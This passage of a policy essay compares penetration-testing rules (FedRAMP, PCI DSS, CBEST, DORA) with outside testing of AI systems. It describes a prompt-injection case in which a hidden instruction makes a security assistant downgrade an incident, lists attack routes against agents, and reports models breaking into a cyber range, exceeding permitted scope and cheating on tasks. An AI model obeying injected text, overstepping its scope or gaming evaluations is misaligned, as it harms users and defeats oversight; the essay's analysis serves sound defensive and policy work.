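The new rules also change Rev5. The earlier requirement, as copied in Cloudaware's *CA-8 Penetration Testing (L)(M)(H)*, called for a test at least once a year and referred providers to the *Penetration Test Guidance*. The current text, in FedRAMP's *Assessment, Authorization, and Monitoring (CA)*, leaves the frequency and the choice of systems "organization-defined". It refers providers to FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Detection and Response* (2026), which names penetration testing as one of several suitable techniques, alongside scanning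 and rewards for outsiders who report flaws. The document has no list of attack routes. Its rules take effect on 7 December 2026, with a grace period until 7 March 2027.

The status of the 2022 guidance is unclear because FedRAMP (2026) does not include it in its collection of legacy documents. The guidance conflicts with the new rules on at least one point. It told testers to bypass firewalls and other blocking devices, much as the card industry's guidance does, but FedRAMP now says that providers should not weaken security to make testing easier. Under the newer advice, a tester may spend much of a short engagement trying to get past the firewall.

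FedRAMP had a reasonable motive for the change, because a provider could cover all six routes so lightly that the list did little good. FedRAMP tells providers not to treat its requirements as "a static checklist", and the new rules require them to search continuously for weaknesses. Its *20x Key Security Indicators* (2025) also required providers to apply every indicator to everything inside the assessment boundary, so a provider following that document could not leave out a machine inside the boundary for convenience.

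But providers are again tempted to narrow the penetration test. *FedRAMP Penetration Testing*, by Elevate, a consultancy that helps providers prepare, advises them to test everything inside the boundary and warns that leaving out the most likely targets "produces a clean report that means nothing". This is good advice, but a provider that ignores it no longer has to explain each attack path it left out. GovRAMP, a similar programme for state and local governments, keeps the old approach and still sets out attack paths in its *Penetration Testing Requirements Guide* (2020, last updated March 2026).

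### Excluding parts of an AI system

A list of machines is a poor starting point for testing an AI system. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf, 2026) gives the example of an AI assistant that helps a company's security team sort its alerts. An attacker hides an instruction in a document that the assistant later retrieves. The assistant follows the instruction and downgrades a serious incident, so no human analyst looks at it. The attacker has not stolen a password or broken into a server, and a segmentation test would have found every barrier intact.

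Allahbakhsh and colleagues propose starting from what the system must achieve. For the assistant, one objective might be that nobody can get a serious incident downgraded without an analyst's confirmation. The testers then work backwards to the behaviour that could violate this objective, and to everything an attacker could use to influence that behaviour, such as prompts, retrieved documents, stored memories, the output of other software, and training data. They also have to state what the attacker can do. For example, a member of the public might be able to plant a web page but not alter the training data.

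The paper illustrates its method with the security assistant and does not report trials on real products. It also does not specify who chooses the objectives. A company that picks easy objectives will get an easy test, much as a merchant can by setting easy success criteria.

An exclusion rule would limit this freedom by requiring developers to show that whatever they left out of a test could not cause the harm in question. Testers would try to prove them wrong. Under PCI DSS, a system can be excluded only if the card data would stay safe even with an intruder in control of that system. For AI, testers could assume that an attacker controls everything the model writes, and check whether the software around it still prevents the harm. The table applies this to five things a developer might leave out. Fine-tuning is extra training that changes how a finished model behaves, and a model's weights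 are the numbers it learned in training.

| Left out of the test | What the developer would have to show | Is there a boundary to test? |
|---|---|---|
| Tools, such as sending email | The software refuses the action whatever the model writes | Yes |
| Memory | Nothing from one conversation can reach another | Yes |
| Fine-tuning | Outsiders cannot retrain the model | Yes, unless the developer sells fine-tuning or publishes the weights |
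| Other languages | The model is as safe in them as in the tested ones | No |
| Use inside the developer's company | The internal version cannot cause the harm | Only for some harms |

The first two rows come closest to segmentation, and testing them doesn't depend on finding the cleverest prompt. If a developer says its chatbot can't send email, testers can write the command themselves, as if they had taken over the model, and see whether anything leaves the system. If the developer says the chatbot has no memory, they can plant an instruction in one conversation and look for its effects in the next.

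Languages are different because the same model answers in all of them. A developer could block every language it had not tested, but testers would then have to test the block with more prompts, using misspellings, code words and mixtures of languages. The developer has no equivalent of a firewall between the prompts it tested and the ones it didn't.

Whether a test can leave out internal use depends on the harm. Access controls may keep the public away from an internal version with fewer safeguards, and testers can attack those controls. But the controls offer no protection against the harm that the model itself might misuse the company's systems. For that, the developer would have to include internal use in the test or put a separate barrier between the model and those systems.

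The rule therefore suits harms that have to pass through other software, such as leaked account records or unauthorised payments. It fails when the model's answer itself is harmful, as with instructions for making a weapon, because the answer does its damage as soon as someone reads it. Filters can catch some of these answers, but testers would have to search for wordings that get through.

Many products can cause both kinds of harm. The company with the security assistant could require an analyst's confirmation before anyone downgrades a serious incident, and testers could check that the assistant cannot bypass this step. But the assistant could still write a misleading summary that persuades the analyst to agree. Allahbakhsh and colleagues rightly count such an indirect effect as a failure of the objective, even though the barrier would have worked as designed.

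Sampling can't replace the missing boundary. If testers drew 3,000 requests at random from ordinary use and found no harmful answers, they could be about 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 requests of that kind would produce one. But an attacker will look for the rare requests that work. Green Clothing's testers could check whether two shops had the same firewall settings, but nobody can be sure in advance that a model will treat two differently worded requests alike.

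### A minimum list of attacks for AI

A mandatory list needs no boundary, so it could cover much of what an exclusion rule can't. Drawing on the routes that Allahbakhsh and colleagues describe, a list for an AI agent might include:

- a user trying directly to override the model's instructions;
- a stranger hiding instructions in a web page, email or document that the agent will read;
- another program returning misleading data to the agent;
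- an attacker planting a false memory that affects later work;
- someone tampering with the data from which the model learns;
- any of these attackers trying to make the agent misuse a tool it has permission to use.

Each entry names a route and lets the tester choose the technique, as FedRAMP's list did. A fixed set of hostile prompts would be easier to check, but developers could train their models to refuse those prompts without making the models much safer. The list could also name the languages to test and set a minimum number of attempts for each route. Allahbakhsh and colleagues likewise want reports to give the number of trials and the success rate.

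Their definition of penetration requires an attacker, so developers would need a separate set of tests for harm in ordinary use.

As under FedRAMP's 2022 guidance, a developer could leave out an attack route that didn't apply, such as planted memories in a product that stores none. It could explain why in the system card, which many developers publish with a new model. A company that builds a product on someone else's model might want to leave out the model, on the grounds that its developer has already tested it. Merchants can do something similar with off-the-shelf web applications, but the excuse is weaker for AI products, because the company may have connected the model to documents and tools that weren't part of the original tests.

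FedRAMP's officials could withhold an authorisation if they disliked a provider's reasons for an omission. Readers of a system card have no such power, so a developer that gave poor reasons would risk little more than criticism. A large customer could do better by making the list a condition of its contract and requiring its approval for any omissions before the test begins.

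## Timing: annual tests of systems that keep changing

A penetration test describes a system as it was on the days when the testers attacked it. An online retailer tested in March may have new software by April, but its bank will still be relying on the March report the following February. In *Beyond the Checkbox*, a set of slides on the PCI Security Standards Council's website, Sosa, Ziegler and Johnson write, "Compliance is a snapshot, Security is continuous." All three work for Novacoast, a security company with an interest in selling more frequent checks, but the months between annual tests support their point.

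### How long a flaw waits

Suppose a company runs a penetration test every 12 months. If a programmer introduces a flaw at a random time between tests, the next test is six months away on average. A company that releases new software every two weeks makes 26 releases between tests. If each release has a 2% chance of introducing a serious flaw, the chance that at least one does is about 41% (1 − 0.98^26).

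An average wait of six months is optimistic, because the next test may miss the flaw. If tests come every T months and each has a probability p of finding the flaw, the average wait is T/2 + T(1 − p)/p months. The first term is the average wait for the next test, and the second is the average time added by tests that miss.

| Time between tests | Chance that a test finds the flaw | Average wait |
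|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 100% | 6 months |
| 12 months | 50% | 18 months |
| 6 months | 50% | 9 months |
| 1 month | 10% | 9.5 months |

On these figures, a weak monthly test beats a much better annual one. But the formula treats each test as an independent chance to find a flaw, and a tool that can't recognise a kind of flaw will miss it every month. All six scanning services that Rahaman and colleagues hired missed the same two flaws in a login page, and monthly scans would probably have kept missing them.

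The formula also applies to flaws the company did not create. A server that nobody has changed can suddenly become vulnerable when someone discovers a weakness in its software.

### A date everyone knows

Critics also complain that companies know when the test is coming. According to WithPCI's *Description of Timeframes Used in PCI DSS Requirements*, companies under the standard should repeat each activity as close to the stated interval as possible without exceeding it. A company tested in March can therefore expect testers again the following March.

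Suppose the retailer's engineers keep a remote-access account with a weak password because it is convenient. They disable it two weeks before the test and restore it two weeks afterwards. Every report is clean, although the account is open for about 11 months of the year. A surprise test would probably expose the account, but more tests on known dates would only inconvenience the engineers.

Tidying up before a test can also improve security, for example if the engineers delete the account permanently. The available figures on whether such fixes last come from vendors. Sosa and colleagues cite Verizon's finding that 14.3% of organisations maintained compliance throughout the year in 2023, down from 27.9% in 2019. The samples are small, as with Verizon's other recent figures, and some of the companies may simply have been short of staff.

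### Testing again after a change

PCI DSS requires a new test after any "significant change", but in its 2015 guidance the PCI Security Standards Council left companies to define the term. The council suggested only that a change might be significant if it could affect the network's security or allow access to card data.

PCI SSC's *What is meant by "significant change" in PCI DSS?* now lists six kinds of change, including new equipment, major upgrades and changes in how card data flows. A company must consider each of these, but it still decides whether the change is significant in its own case. If it decides that a change is significant, it has to pay for a test.

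Hagdahl (2020), in *Guidance to Remain PCI Compliant After Making Changes to Your IT Infrastructure*, written for the assessment firm SecureTrust, describes companies that declare a change insignificant and then fail when the assessor asks about it months later, but he doesn't say how many there are. Honest companies can also find it hard to decide whether a change is significant. Schellman, another assessment firm, asks in *What is a Significant Change Within an Environment?* whether replacing a time server with an identical one would count.

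The rule works best for big, planned projects, such as moving the card database to a new host, and much less well for small changes. A search box added in one of the retailer's 26 releases is not obviously a major upgrade, even if it gives visitors a way into the database. An engineer who opens a firewall for an afternoon and forgets to close it may leave no record to evaluate.

Service providers have had to run segmentation tests, which check the barriers around their card systems, every six months since 1 February 2018, according to PCI SSC's *How does PCI DSS Requirement 11.3.4.1 impact timing of penetration tests*. Before that, the tests were annual. For a broken barrier that the tests can detect, the change cut the average time to discovery from six months to three. These tests are simpler than a full penetration test and would not find a flaw in a web application.

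**Retesting repairs.** Repeating an attack is a good way to catch failed repairs, because testers only need to check whether it still works, and the answer is usually clear. In its guidance, the Council asks for the retest within a "reasonable period" but gives no number of days. It expects the retest to cover medium and high risks, but for internal tests the company decides which risks those are. A retest also reveals little about flaws that the testers missed the first time or that a later release introduced.

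A bug bounty programme pays outsiders who report flaws. They can look at any time of year, so if engineers hide a remote-access account for two weeks, outsiders can still find it later. But the company chooses which systems qualify and how much to pay, and outsiders usually can't start from inside the network. Nobody records everything they tried, so a month without reports could mean that the site is secure or that the rewards are too small.

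Continuous testing services attack a system throughout the year, often after each release, and rely heavily on automation. They could catch the faulty search box within days if their tools recognise the flaw. The tools' limited ability to recognise flaws was a serious problem until recently, which is why the Council insists that a person interpret the results.

### When an attack costs $168

Automated attackers have since become much more capable. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) on 1 December 2026, describes two OpenAI models that broke into AISI's hardest simulated company network without human help, even though the institute had not planted a route in. Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the models formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built their own tools.

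GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, with a median cost of $168 and a median time of 15.4 hours. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the fastest run took five hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The network had taken five months to build, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol never got through it.

Several conditions made the task easier than attacking a real company:

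- The models ran without their cybersecurity safeguards.
- Automated protection was running on the machines, but no person or AI was responding to intrusions.
- A group of Windows security features was off because it worked badly in the simulation.
- The machines' security updates dated from before September 2026.
- The network was small, with no cloud services or real users.
- An error in a router's settings let the models pose as machines inside the network, so they could skip the outer defences.

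The goal was also narrow, since the models only had to recover the scrambled password of one administrator account. But the absence of human defenders matters less for a penetration test than for a red-team exercise, because a penetration test isn't meant to measure how defenders respond.

At $168 a run, attacking the retailer's system after each of its 26 releases a year would cost $4,368 for model use alone. If an engineer costing $1,000 a day spent one day reading each set of results, that would add $26,000 and bring the total to $30,368, about the same as the careful annual test in the earlier illustration. A run that stops at the first successful route also leaves other routes unexplored, so finding them would take more runs.

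An annual interval made sense when the main expense was a skilled tester's time. It is harder to defend when criminals can attack cheaply all year and their tools improve between tests. UK AISI tracks the length of hacking tasks that models can complete reliably. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, the institute estimated in February 2026 that this length was doubling every 4.7 months, which is almost a sixfold increase in a year, and newer models have since beaten that pace.

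Criminals may soon have similar tools. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that freely downloadable models are four to five months behind the best closed ones on a set of cyber tasks. Users can remove a downloaded model's safeguards. If that lag holds, a capability that first appears in a closed model just after the retailer's March test could be freely available by September. AISI warns that the lag may not hold for the most recent jumps in capability.

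This leaves open what the attacking model should target. Gooding reports on the blog of the security vendor Socket, in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, that independent tests found GPT-6 Astra going beyond its permitted scope. The attacking model's successes also need checking. METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on software tasks more than any public model it had evaluated with the same setup, in one case by extracting hidden source code that revealed the answer.

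The company also still decides who reads the results. If it runs 26 tests and shows its assessor only the one with the fewest findings, its bank learns no more than before, and perhaps less. And if nobody has time to fix the problems, frequent testing builds up the record of known, unfixed vulnerabilities that Schneier thought companies would want to shred.

### How long outsiders have before an AI launch

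The timing problem for AI developers centres on launches. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) says the report relied on eight people familiar with the matter and covered testing by both staff and outside groups. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that some testers had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4. OpenAI defended its use of automated tools and its testing of "near final" models.

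The table gives more exact dates for GPT-6.2 Astra, taken from UK AISI's cyber tests and from the *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) by SecureBio, an organisation that tests models for biological risks.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 October | SecureBio receives access |
| 30 October | SecureBio reports preliminary findings |
| 6 November | OpenAI supplies updated versions |
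| 10–13 November | UK AISI runs its cyber tests |
| 13 November | SecureBio delivers its final report |
| 17 November | OpenAI launches the model |

SecureBio had access 22 days before the launch, which is better than the worst cases of 2025 but far short of six months. UK AISI's tests took four days and ended four days before the launch, leaving little time to fix anything difficult. Two outside groups and one model are too few to establish a trend, and automated tests can do more in a week than they could in 2023. Returning to six months would also greatly slow releases. METR published its summary on GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June, and OpenAI had launched two newer flagship models by 17 November.

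### Whether the tested version is the released one

The card industry has a rule for a similar problem. A company may have testers attack a copy of its system to avoid disrupting business, but the testers must check that the copy has the same controls as the live system. The company must then repair the live system and have the testers repeat the attacks.

For AI, the first thing to match is the checkpoint, a saved state of the model at one point in its training. METR received the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol. Testing an earlier checkpoint can give a misleading result, even if it has the same name. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack in six of ten attempts, up from three for the earlier one. With so few attempts, the difference could be luck, but the newer checkpoint also solved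 a second simulation that no previous model had solved.

SecureBio's results show that matching the checkpoint isn't enough. All the variants it tested shared one checkpoint but had different safeguards. In one test, SecureBio asked for help evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. With OpenAI's separate screening programs switched off, the first variant refused only 2.1% of these requests. Comparable versions of earlier models had refused them all. SecureBio reported this, and OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused 100%.

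This is a good example of a repair and retest before launch, completed in under three weeks. Variants with the full production safeguards had already refused every request, so the fix strengthened a second layer of protection. However, the retest used the same benchmark, so a perfect score doesn't prove that the model would refuse other kinds of request.

### What would count as a significant change to an AI system

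PCI DSS's six kinds of change translate quite well:

| Change under PCI DSS | Possible equivalent for AI |
|---|---|
| New equipment or software | A new tool, such as permission to send email |
| Replacement or major upgrade | A new checkpoint, or further training |
| New flow or storage of card data | Memory between conversations, or access to new documents |
| New boundary | Public release of an internal model |
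| Change to supporting systems | New settings for screening programs or monitoring |
| Change of supplier | A different underlying model from another developer |

The scope of a retest could depend on what changed. If a developer lets its chatbot send email, testers would need to try to make it send the wrong emails, but they could probably keep their earlier biology results. But a new checkpoint would put every earlier result in doubt.

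Developers that decide for themselves which changes are significant will be tempted to find excuses, as Hagdahl's companies were. To avoid this, a developer could run a fixed set of cheap automated tests after every change, however small, and call in human testers whenever a result moved by more than an agreed amount. A fall in refusals from 100% to 2.1% would have exceeded any sensible threshold. But the fixed set would miss harms it didn't measure, and a developer could train its model to do well on it.

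A model can also become less safe without changing, when somebody publishes a new way around its safeguards. Testing only after changes would miss this, so developers would still need tests at regular intervals. Outside assessors who stay with a developer between launches could help. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports that OpenAI signed agreements with four such assessors on 16 November. He welcomes the step but says it falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised.

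AI red teaming has one timing advantage over penetration testing, which is that outsiders can test a public chatbot on a date the developer doesn't know. Anyone with an account can question the chatbot, whereas an outsider who attacks a retailer's network without permission is probably committing a crime. Outside groups could therefore repeat their pre-launch tests a month or two later to see whether the safeguards had weakened. They could test only the public version, though, and the model might still detect the test.

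## The tester: who chooses, pays and vets them

Under PCI DSS, a retailer's own employee can count as an independent tester. Most people would expect more than that. The word "independent" has at least three meanings here:

- organisational independence, where the tester neither runs the system nor answers to those who do;
- commercial independence, where the tester loses no income by reporting bad news;
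- independent selection, where someone other than the tested company picks the tester.

The retailer's employee has only organisational independence. An outside testing firm also has it, but hopes to win next year's contract. A charity that lives on donations may have no contract to lose, but it can often test only the companies that invite it. In the Gujarat experiment, the auditors who reported more honestly were selected independently and paid a fee that the factory did not control.

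### What PCI DSS asks for

PCI DSS requires only organisational independence, which still allows a close relationship between the tester and the compliance assessor. In its 2015 guidance, the PCI Security Standards Council wrote that a firm assessing a company's compliance cannot also carry out the penetration test if it helped to install, maintain or support the target systems. This implies that a firm with no such role can do both. A merchant could therefore buy the test and the assessment from one firm, whose assessor would judge a colleague's report. A good firm would keep the two teams apart, but the Council doesn't ask for this in its guidance.

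The Council does not certify penetration testers, and it does not validate or endorse the qualifications that its guidance lists. According to Knowles and colleagues, candidates for one of these, Certified Ethical Hacker, sat only a multiple-choice exam, while candidates for another, Offensive Security Certified Professional, took a demanding practical exam in a virtual lab.

The guidance also suggests questions to ask a prospective tester, such as how many years of experience it has, whether it has tested companies of a similar size, and whether it knows the technology. These questions can help a merchant find a good tester, but a merchant can skip them if it wants an easy test. The only outsider likely to notice is the assessor, whom the merchant also pays.

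### What British accreditation checks

Britain has gone further than the card industry in vetting testers. CREST, a non-profit body whose members are security firms, accredits companies and examines individuals. CHECK, the government scheme for testing public bodies, does the same for firms that want to test those bodies.

CREST's exams have three main levels, which Knowles and colleagues say assume 2,500, 6,000 and 10,000 hours of experience. Ten thousand hours is five or six years of full-time work. A firm applying for CREST membership has to show how it protects information, runs projects, carries out tests, and vets and trains staff. A firm applying to CHECK must submit its testing method and examples of earlier reports, and employ at least one qualified team leader and one qualified team member, both with security clearance.

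People in the trade mostly praised these schemes and thought Britain led the world in setting standards for testers. Some of the praise came from people whose employers had a stake in the schemes, since 18 of the 32 testers interviewed worked for CREST members and ten for CHECK-approved companies. But the exams are a real barrier to anyone who can only run a scanner.

They are less useful for catching a skilled tester who does thin work. The sample reports that a firm sends to CHECK are presumably among its best, and Knowles and colleagues do not mention either scheme inspecting reports from ordinary jobs. Complaints might expose thin work, but CREST's *Complaints Process Company v8.0* (2022) covers only complaints from clients, potential clients or CREST itself. That excludes a bank that relied on a merchant's test, and a merchant that wanted a thin test has no reason to complain.

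A testing firm that wants to be rehired can have a financial reason to write comfortable reports, even if its testers passed an exam years ago. Suppose the firm makes $5,000 profit on an annual test, and the customer rehires it each year with a probability of 80% if its reports are comfortable reading and 50% if they are awkward. If r is the chance of being rehired, the expected number of further jobs is r/(1 − r), which is four for comfortable reports and one for awkward ones. Awkward reports therefore lose the firm three jobs on average, or $15,000 in profit.

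The threat of expulsion could deter the firm from doing thin work. If losing its accreditation would cost the firm $1 million, the expected loss would exceed the $15,000 once the chance of expulsion rose above 1.5%. On these invented figures, a scheme would need to inspect only a small share of reports, but it would have to recognise thin work and be willing to expel a member for it.

### The leaked exam notes

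CREST had to decide how to discipline a member after someone posted several hundred files on GitHub and Dropbox in August 2020. Many carried the name of NCC Group, a security firm based in Manchester. According to Computing's *NCC Group's internal training data*, one file offered a "clone of the app exam so u can pass 1st time".

*CREST Concludes Investigation and Responds to NCC Group Exam Leak Scandal* (Muncaster, 2021) describes the year-long inquiry. The investigator interviewed 22 people in confidence and found 25 of about 400 files concerning. CREST concluded that on two occasions between 2012 and 2014, NCC Group employees and exam candidates had broken its code of conduct and their confidentiality agreements. It found no sign that any candidate had gained an advantage.

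CREST held NCC Group "vicariously responsible" as the employer and imposed new requirements on its security and procedures, but did not expel it. NCC Group (2021) accepted the requirements and pointed out that the investigator had found no evidence that the company knew of or condoned the breaches. Nobody has established who posted the files, according to PortSwigger's *CREST investigation holds NCC Group responsible amid cheating scandal* (2021).

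The penalty may well have been fair for breaches that were at least six years old, but the process is harder for outsiders to judge. The chair of CREST in Britain was a director of NCC Group and stood aside from the inquiry. An investigator with no links to the security industry gathered the facts, but a panel from other member firms examined his report and made the recommendations. Such a panel might be lenient with a firm because its own members could one day be in the same position, or harsh because the firm is a competitor. CREST did not publish the full report, saying that doing so would have exposed people who had spoken in confidence (The Register, *We'd love to report on the outcome of the CREST exam cheatsheet*, 2021).

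The case shows how hard it is for a members' body to convince outsiders that it has disciplined a member properly. It was about exams, so it isn't evidence that NCC Group's customers received poor tests. Brian Honan, a security consultant quoted by Muncaster, wanted stronger ways to hold individuals, companies and certification bodies to account, as other professions have.

### Threat-led testing, step by step

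Financial authorities have tried a stronger remedy, in which a regulator takes part throughout the test. The Bank of England and Britain's other financial regulators have run one such scheme, CBEST, since 2014. The European Central Bank followed in 2018 with TIBER-EU, a common framework for similar tests, and the EU has since put this approach into law in its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA).

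The Bank of England's *CBEST Implementation Guide* of 2024 sets out the procedure. The regulators can choose a firm for testing or request a test after an incident, and a firm can also ask for one. A firm the regulators choose, such as a large bank, receives a letter and has 40 working days to get in touch. It then forms a control group of a few senior people who will know about the test. No other staff may know, including those who watch for intruders. If the secret gets out, the group must tell the regulator immediately.

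The regulator names the business services to test, those whose failure could seriously harm customers or the financial system. The bank proposes the computer systems behind each service and gives its reasons. The two sides agree on what the testers should try to achieve, such as stealing or altering particular data. The testers attack live systems unless there is a legal or ethical obstacle. A bank could still leave out a system it didn't want tested if the regulator had never heard of it, but it couldn't limit the test to two internet addresses and present that as a test of the whole bank.

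The bank then hires a threat intelligence provider, which studies likely attackers, and a penetration testing provider, which carries out the attack. Both must be CREST members with certified staff, and the Bank of England must have accredited them for this work. The contracts should include clauses that the regulator supplies, under which the bank hands over both drafts and final documents on request.

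The intelligence provider spends about ten weeks studying the bank as a criminal would and writes scenarios based on real attackers. Guidance described by CREST calls for at least two scenarios. The regulator then holds a three-hour workshop, where the testers show how each step of their plan follows from a scenario. This makes it hard for the bank and the testers to quietly agree on attacks that the bank will probably withstand. If the intelligence provider finds a serious security hole early, the bank may fix it but must tell the regulator, and the testers can carry on as if the hole were still there.

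The penetration testing phase takes about 14 weeks, including planning, the attack and review. During the attack, the testers usually report their progress every week. Testers who get stuck may receive a "leg up", meaning help to reach the next stage, much like Haroon Meer's cards. The regulator must agree to the help, and the testers must record it in their report.

Afterwards the testers assess how well the defenders noticed and responded, and say what else they themselves could have done with more time. The bank writes a repair plan, agrees changes to it with the regulator, and reports on its progress for six to 12 months or longer. The bank does not pass or fail the test. The average project takes nine to 12 months from launch to final plan.

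CBEST lets the bank choose and pay the testers, so they are not fully independent of it. It relies instead on the presence of a regulator who gains nothing from a favourable result and has seen other banks' tests. A tester who goes easy on the bank has to do so in front of the regulator, and risks losing an accreditation worth far more than one contract. The CBEST guide also makes testers responsible for telling the regulator if they suspect that the bank has manipulated the test, for example by warning its defenders.

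Before sharing a report with the regulator, the bank must remove technical evidence, such as server names and the commands the testers typed, because a leak would help criminals. The regulator can still learn that the testers tried a scenario and how far they got, but it would struggle to judge whether a better team would have got further.

The regulators have recently begun to press firms to change testers. In the Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025), a yearly account of the findings, they "strongly encourage" firms to use a different provider each time and promise closer scrutiny of those that don't. They give diversity of methods as a reason, but rotation also reduces the reward for pleasing the customer, because a tester that doesn't expect a bank to rehire it has no future work there to lose. The tester may still want a reputation among other banks for being easy to work with,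 and Gujarat's auditors filed false reports despite a three-year limit on working for the same factory.

### What DORA adds

TIBER-EU divides the work between intelligence and attack providers in a similar way, and requires evidence of experience from both. *Threat intelligence providers*, a page from an unofficial copy of the TIBER-EU documents, calls for at least three references from a firm's earlier assignments. References are a sensible check on skill, but they also give providers another reason to keep their customers happy.

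DORA requires certain firms to carry out tests of this kind. Article 26 covers the test and Article 27 the testers. Technical standards that the European Commission adopted in 2025 supply the details.

| | CBEST | DORA |
|---|---|---|
| Who is tested | Mainly firms that the UK regulators select | Firms that the authorities identify, normally at least every three years |
| Scope | Regulator names the services, firm proposes the systems | Firm proposes the functions to test, authority validates the scope |
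| Testers | Outside firms that the Bank of England has accredited | Outside firms, or in some cases the firm's own staff |
| Length of attack | No fixed minimum (about 14 weeks for planning, attack and review together) | At least 12 weeks |
| After the attack | Review workshop with the regulator | Testers and defenders replay the attack together |
| Formal result | Repair plan | Repair plan and an attestation from the authority |

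DORA is looser than CBEST about testers. Article 27 requires them to be skilled, of good repute and insured against misconduct and negligence. They must either be certified by an accreditation body or adhere to a formal code of conduct. A firm may use its own staff if the authority approves and is satisfied there is no conflict of interest, but it must use external testers for every third test. The most significant banks must always use external testers, and the intelligence provider must be external in every case.

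The minimum length prevents a firm from buying a three-day test and calling it threat-led. Twelve weeks of light work would still meet the rule, but it would be harder to hide in the joint replay, where testers and defenders go over the attack together and compare what the testers did with what the defenders saw. The replay is mainly meant to teach the defenders, but the defenders' logs also provide a record of the testers' activity that the testers did not write, which an ordinary penetration test report lacks.

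The attestation confirms that the test followed the rules, not that the firm is secure. It allows authorities in other EU countries to accept the test without ordering their own.

### What the tests find, and who can afford them

The Bank of England's account for 2025 covers 13 CBEST assessments, in which testers used 469 successful tactics, about 36 per firm. Many of the weaknesses they found were basic, including systems nobody had updated, passwords in spreadsheets and shared folders, poor separation between networks, and help desks that did little to check who was calling. Defenders often missed the early stages of an attack because they had set up their alarms badly.

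Firms had meanwhile scored themselves above the target in every area of a separate assessment of their threat intelligence work. That assessment measures something else, so the two results don't contradict each other, but they show why a regulator might want an attack as well as a questionnaire.

These are among the most closely supervised companies in Britain, and presumably most of them already bought ordinary penetration tests. The figures don't show that those tests failed, because the firms may have known about some of the weaknesses and not fixed them. The Bank also doesn't say how many firms would have lost control of an important service, and a single attack can involve many successful tactics.

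The year before, regulators had also reported "continued gaps" in basic defences, according to Financial Institutions News' *Regulators publish cyber findings for 2024*. The gaps may persist because different firms take part each year and each has to learn the same lessons, or because firms fix what the testers found but not the cause, which the Bank warns against. A commentator quoted in Professional Security's *Bank of England on cyber defences* called CBESTs "limited point in time assessments" and wanted firms to combine them with automated testing of their controls. Even the strongest form of penetration test therefore has the same timing problem as the annual one.

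The Bank's guide gives no price. If two analysts worked for the ten weeks of the intelligence phase and four testers for the 14 weeks of the testing phase, they would do 76 weeks of work, or 380 days. At $1,000 a day, that would cost roughly $380,000, nearly 13 times the careful test in the earlier illustration, not counting the bank's own staff or the repairs.

Few small firms could justify that expense. The number of accredited providers is also limited, and the Bank's timetable allows for delays in finding one. The regulator's own specialists attend meetings for months and follow the repairs for longer. Regulators spend that effort on firms whose failure would hurt many others. Since 2024 they have also encouraged a wider range of firms to use a related scheme, STAR-FS, but none of this helps the small online shop whose test started the complaint.

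### Who picks the outside testers of AI

AI developers mostly choose their own outside testers, as merchants do. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, says in its *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) that its members use outside assessments "where appropriate", which leaves them a lot of discretion. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) argues that AI receives less rigorous outside scrutiny than company accounts, consumer products or food.

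Access can matter more than money. METR is funded by donations, so a developer can't cut its fee, and it promises to disclose any conflict of interest it can't avoid. But METR needs developers to give it access to their models and free usage. A developer that disliked a report could decline to take part next time. METR has still published a blunt review of Anthropic's risk report, so the risk of losing access doesn't always prevent frank reporting.

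*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a 2026 paper on evaluators who work inside AI companies, proposes a contract that settles what the evaluators may see, how they handle secrets, what conflicts of interest they must avoid, and what legal protection they have. The paper warns that a developer with too much control over evaluators' notes could undermine the assessment. It also suggests rotating evaluators, as the Bank of England does. Rotation would be harder in AI, because few groups have the skills and a newcomer would need time to learn the developer's systems.

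Developers can follow the EU's voluntary *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter, which applies to the most capable models, commits signatories to having both their own staff and qualified, independent outsiders evaluate a model. A developer can go without the outsiders if the model is similar to, or at least as safe as, one already shown to be safe, or if the developer searched early for qualified evaluators and could not appoint any.

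To qualify, evaluators must have expertise in the risk and in testing models, have good information security, and agree to protect the developer's commercial secrets. These conditions are reasonable, but the developer chooses the evaluator. A developer that looks for a qualified evaluator and fails to find one is exempt, so a developer that doesn't want outside scrutiny benefits from a shortage of evaluators. It must still allow for the missing evidence when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, but that is a weaker restraint than CBEST's rule that a test cannot proceed until the firm has hired accredited providers.

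**The evaluators' own standard.** The research lab Transluce presented the launch of the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of independent evaluation groups. The Forum's first standard, AEF-1, sets minimum conditions for access, independence and transparency in outside evaluations.

A developer that prefers a superficial test could ignore AEF-1, just as a merchant can ignore the Penetration Testing Execution Standard. But AI evaluators may have more bargaining power than penetration testers because there are so few of them. If every respected group refused work that didn't meet AEF-1, a developer would have to accept the conditions or release its model without a respected group's evaluation. This would fail if one credible group accepted worse terms in exchange for access, much as the cheaper testing firm wins the merchant's contract.

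**The White House accord.** Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. The commitment is part of a voluntary accord that companies signed with President Trump in September. As under PCI DSS, the companies hire their own auditors.

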